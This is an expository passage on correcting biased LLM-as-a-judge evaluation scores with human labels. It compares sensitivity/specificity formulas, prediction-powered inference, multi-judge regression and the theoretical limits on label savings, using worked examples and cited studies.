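[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J².

Here p is the judged rate on n responses and θ is the corrected rate. The specificity q₀ is estimated from m₀ responses labeled wrong, and the sensitivity q₁ from m₁ responses labeled correct. Dividing by J² makes the corrected rate very uncertain when the judge is poor.

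Suppose the judge in the example marks 10,000 responses, and experts label another 200 drawn at random. They find 120 correct responses, of which the judge accepts 108, and 80 wrong ones, of which it rejects 48. The corrected estimate of the share of correct responses is 60%, with a 95% margin of about 11 points. The 200 labels alone give the same estimate with a margin of only 6.8 points, so an evaluator would do better to ignore the judge than to use this correction.

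Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats using the labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to exceed about 0.85, even with unlimited judged responses. When both are 0.9, the correction helps only for true rates between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, so whether the correction helps depends on the task as well as the judge.

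One of their examples understates how many labels the correction usually requires. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, they find that about 200 labels give an interval less than 10 points wide. But the judged rate in that example is 30%, which is what this judge would give a model that got everything wrong. The corrected rate is therefore zero, and the interval is short partly because it can't extend below zero. For a judged rate of 50%, the variance formula implies that an interval 10 points wide would take about 880 labels, split equally between correct and wrong responses. Estimating the rate from labels alone, without the judge, would take about 340.

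### Prediction-powered inference

Another correction uses the same labels more efficiently. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, describe the simplest form of this method, prediction-powered inference:

estimate = judge's mean on the unlabelled responses + mean of (label − verdict) on the labelled ones.

Labels and verdicts are 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. In the example, the judge accepts 140 of the 200 labelled responses and the experts accept 120, so the mean difference (label minus verdict) is −10 percentage points. Adding this to the judge's 70% gives a corrected score of 60%.

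A tuned version averages this estimate with the mean of the labels, using weights λ and 1 − λ respectively. The best λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the labels, and is about 0.56 here. If the verdicts and labels are unrelated, the best λ is 0 and the estimate uses only the labels, so a useless judge does little harm. The table compares the methods on the example.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
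|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 70% | ±0.9 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity formula | 60% | ±10.9 points |
| 200 labels alone | 60% | ±6.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 60% | ±6.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 60% | ±5.8 points |

The judge alone has by far the smallest margin, but around the wrong value.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples prediction-powered inference is always at least as precise as the sensitivity and specificity formula. They also tested both methods on Chatbot Arena votes that compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Each comparison had 414 to 494 votes, and they used a tenth of them as labels. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with the formula, 35 to 44 with simple prediction-powered inference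 and 27 to 30 with the tuned version. The judges seem to have contributed almost nothing even to the tuned version, since the 41 to 49 labels alone should give an interval of about 23 to 26 points.

One advantage of the older formula is that the labelled sample can contain a different share of correct responses from the test. Suppose the experts had deliberately labelled 100 correct and 100 wrong responses. The judge would have accepted 130 of them, and prediction-powered inference would have subtracted 15 points instead of 10, giving 55%. The older formula would still have given 60%, because it uses the labels only to measure the judge's error rates. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation. But their result assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in the labelled sample and the test, which may not hold if, for example, the test responses are longer or harder to judge.

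### One correction for two models

A judge's sensitivity and specificity can depend on which model it is judging, so measuring them once and using them for every model can produce badly wrong estimates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this by comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, where the answer key gives the true scores. On the biology questions, Gemma was 4.8 points better. The table shows the estimates with Mistral Large as the judge.

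| Method | Gemma's lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge preferred the weaker model, and the shared correction made the error much worse. This follows from the formula. With the same error rates for both models,

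corrected gap = judged gap / J,

so a shared correction can stretch the gap but never change which model is ahead. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen and only 0.09 for Gemma. Dividing −12.7 by 0.38 gives about −33, which suggests that the shared error rates came from Qwen's answers.

Using separate error rates removed the confident mistake but made the interval too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference found the right winner but overstated its lead, and its interval narrowly missed the true value. The overestimate was almost the same with a second judge, Gemma 4 31B. An unlucky labelled sample would explain this, because the tuned method relies mostly on the labels when the judge is poor.

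Fiedler recommends publishing each model's sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals, and making weaker claims if J is low or differs between models. But a small difference in J isn't enough to justify sharing one correction between models. On the mathematics questions, the two models were almost tied and the interval for the difference in J included zero, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie.

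### Regression across many judges

Developers who test a new model often have labels for the outputs of older ones. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (*Beyond Consensus*, 2025) tried to reuse such labels by combining many judges. Fourteen models wrote comments on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students and also judged whether each comment was valid. Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones.

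This leniency is easy to overlook when most responses are good. If 93% of a model's comments are valid, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25 accepts 94.5% of them, which is close to the true rate. If only 60% are valid, the same judge accepts about 88%.

The researchers, most of them at the National University of Singapore, treated the correction as a regression problem. For model i and judge j, the predicted acceptance rate is

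gᵢ × sⱼ + (1 − gᵢ) × (1 − cⱼ),

where gᵢ is the model's true share of valid comments, sⱼ is the judge's sensitivity and cⱼ is its specificity. The 14 models and 14 judges give 196 observed rates and 42 unknowns. A program looks for the values that best fit the observed rates, with a penalty for departing from what the human labels show. Without that penalty, the program can't reliably tell a good model from a lenient set of judges, and the largest error was 15.8 percentage points.

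With labels for five models, the reported maximum error fell to 1.2 points. The worst single judge had been off by 17.6 points, and the best voting rule, which rejected a comment if at least four of the 14 judges did, by up to 2.8 points. The labelling took about 200 person-hours, according to *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a summary of the project by the Singapore group AICET.

The 1.2-point figure is limited evidence that the correction works. Only six models had labels, so using five for the correction left one for the test. The "maximum" is therefore the error on a single model, averaged over the six possible choices, whereas 17.6 and 2.8 are the largest errors among all six. The test was also fairly easy because the models were similar, with five between 92.8% and 95.4% and one at 86.5%. The regression did better than guessing, without any judge, that each model matched the average of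 the other five, which would have been wrong by 2.3 points on average.

The method also assumes that each judge has the same error rates for every model. That assumption seems to have been accurate enough for these comments, but it was false for the biology answers in Fiedler's study. The method would be least reliable for a new model with an unusual style or unusually subtle mistakes, and labels from older models might not reveal the problem.

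### The limit on label savings

A better formula can't remove the need for labels. Dorner and colleagues proved that, however many responses the judge marks, its verdicts can multiply the value of a random sample of labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the labels. In the running example ρ² is about 0.29, so 200 labels are worth at most 280.

Their main result applies when the judge is no more accurate than the tested model, with the share of its verdicts that match the labels at least one half and no higher than the model's true score. In that case ρ² can't exceed one half, so the judge can at best halve the number of labels an evaluator needs, for example from 1,000 to 500.

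This is because such a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model does. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. The judge rejects all ten wrong answers but also ten correct ones, so it is right 90% of the time, yet only half of the answers it rejects are wrong. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the true labels (ρ²) is 0.44, so combining 200 verified labels with the judge's scores gives an estimate about as precise as 360 verified labels alone would.

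The limit applies to unbiased estimates of a right-or-wrong score from labels chosen at random. It is a maximum, and the actual gain can be much smaller. The judge in the running example is right 78% of the time about a model that scores 60%, so the limit of two doesn't apply, yet the gain is only 40%. When Dorner and colleagues tested judges on MMLU and MT-Bench, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's stated probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the factor rose slightly above two for Llama 3 70B but stayed below it for the stronger Claude 3.5.

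Evaluators need fewer verified labels when judging is much easier than answering. If the judge makes only a fifth as many mistakes as the tested model, the maximum reduction in labels rises from a factor of 2 to a factor of 10. A matcher with a reference answer can meet that condition, and so can a strong judge that checks a small model. The newest models are the hardest case because they may be better than any available judge. Choosing which responses to label, instead of sampling them at random, can also help. In the researchers' tests, however, sorting the questions into groups and correcting each group separately rarely reduced the number of labels needed by more than a factor of two, compared with using only labels sampled in the same way.

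Later work has refined the corrections without overturning the limit. Chen, Lu and colleagues showed that, for right-or-wrong verdicts, the tuned method is already as precise in large samples as any standard method can be with the same data. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and offers a version in which they vary between groups of responses. Knowing in advance how bad a judge can be gives evaluators extra information that the 2024 proof doesn't take into account, but they need a good reason to believe that assumption holds for the model they are testing.

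### When nobody can supply a trustworthy label

All these formulas assume that the labels are correct. If the people who write the labels make the same mistakes as the judge, the correction can't detect them. Suppose that 60% of a model's responses are correct and another 10% are wrong but so fluent that both the judge and the labellers accept them. If both judge every other response correctly, both accept 70%, the measured error is zero, and the "corrected" score is still 70%. More labels of the same kind would narrow the margin of error without moving the estimate closer to 60%.

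In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out that rating criteria often have several valid interpretations, but the usual way of checking a judge reduces the human ratings to a single label for each item. For example, two physicians might reasonably disagree about whether an answer on chest pain explains the danger without causing panic. If neither is wrong, the share of "correct" answers that a judge accepts has little meaning.

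Evaluators can then switch to estimating what share of physicians would approve of the answer. A random sample of physicians can supply trustworthy labels for that, and the same corrections apply. The result describes professional opinion, which may be what the evaluator wants, but it doesn't show which answers would help patients most.

Using a stronger model or a panel of judges to write the labels doesn't solve the problem either, because the correction would then bring one judge's scores closer to those of other judges. Zhu and colleagues, who use a panel's average as their reference, acknowledge that it is no substitute for ground truth. For the research proposals in *TASTE*, each verified label would require someone to carry out the experiments, and correcting the judge would take many such labels.
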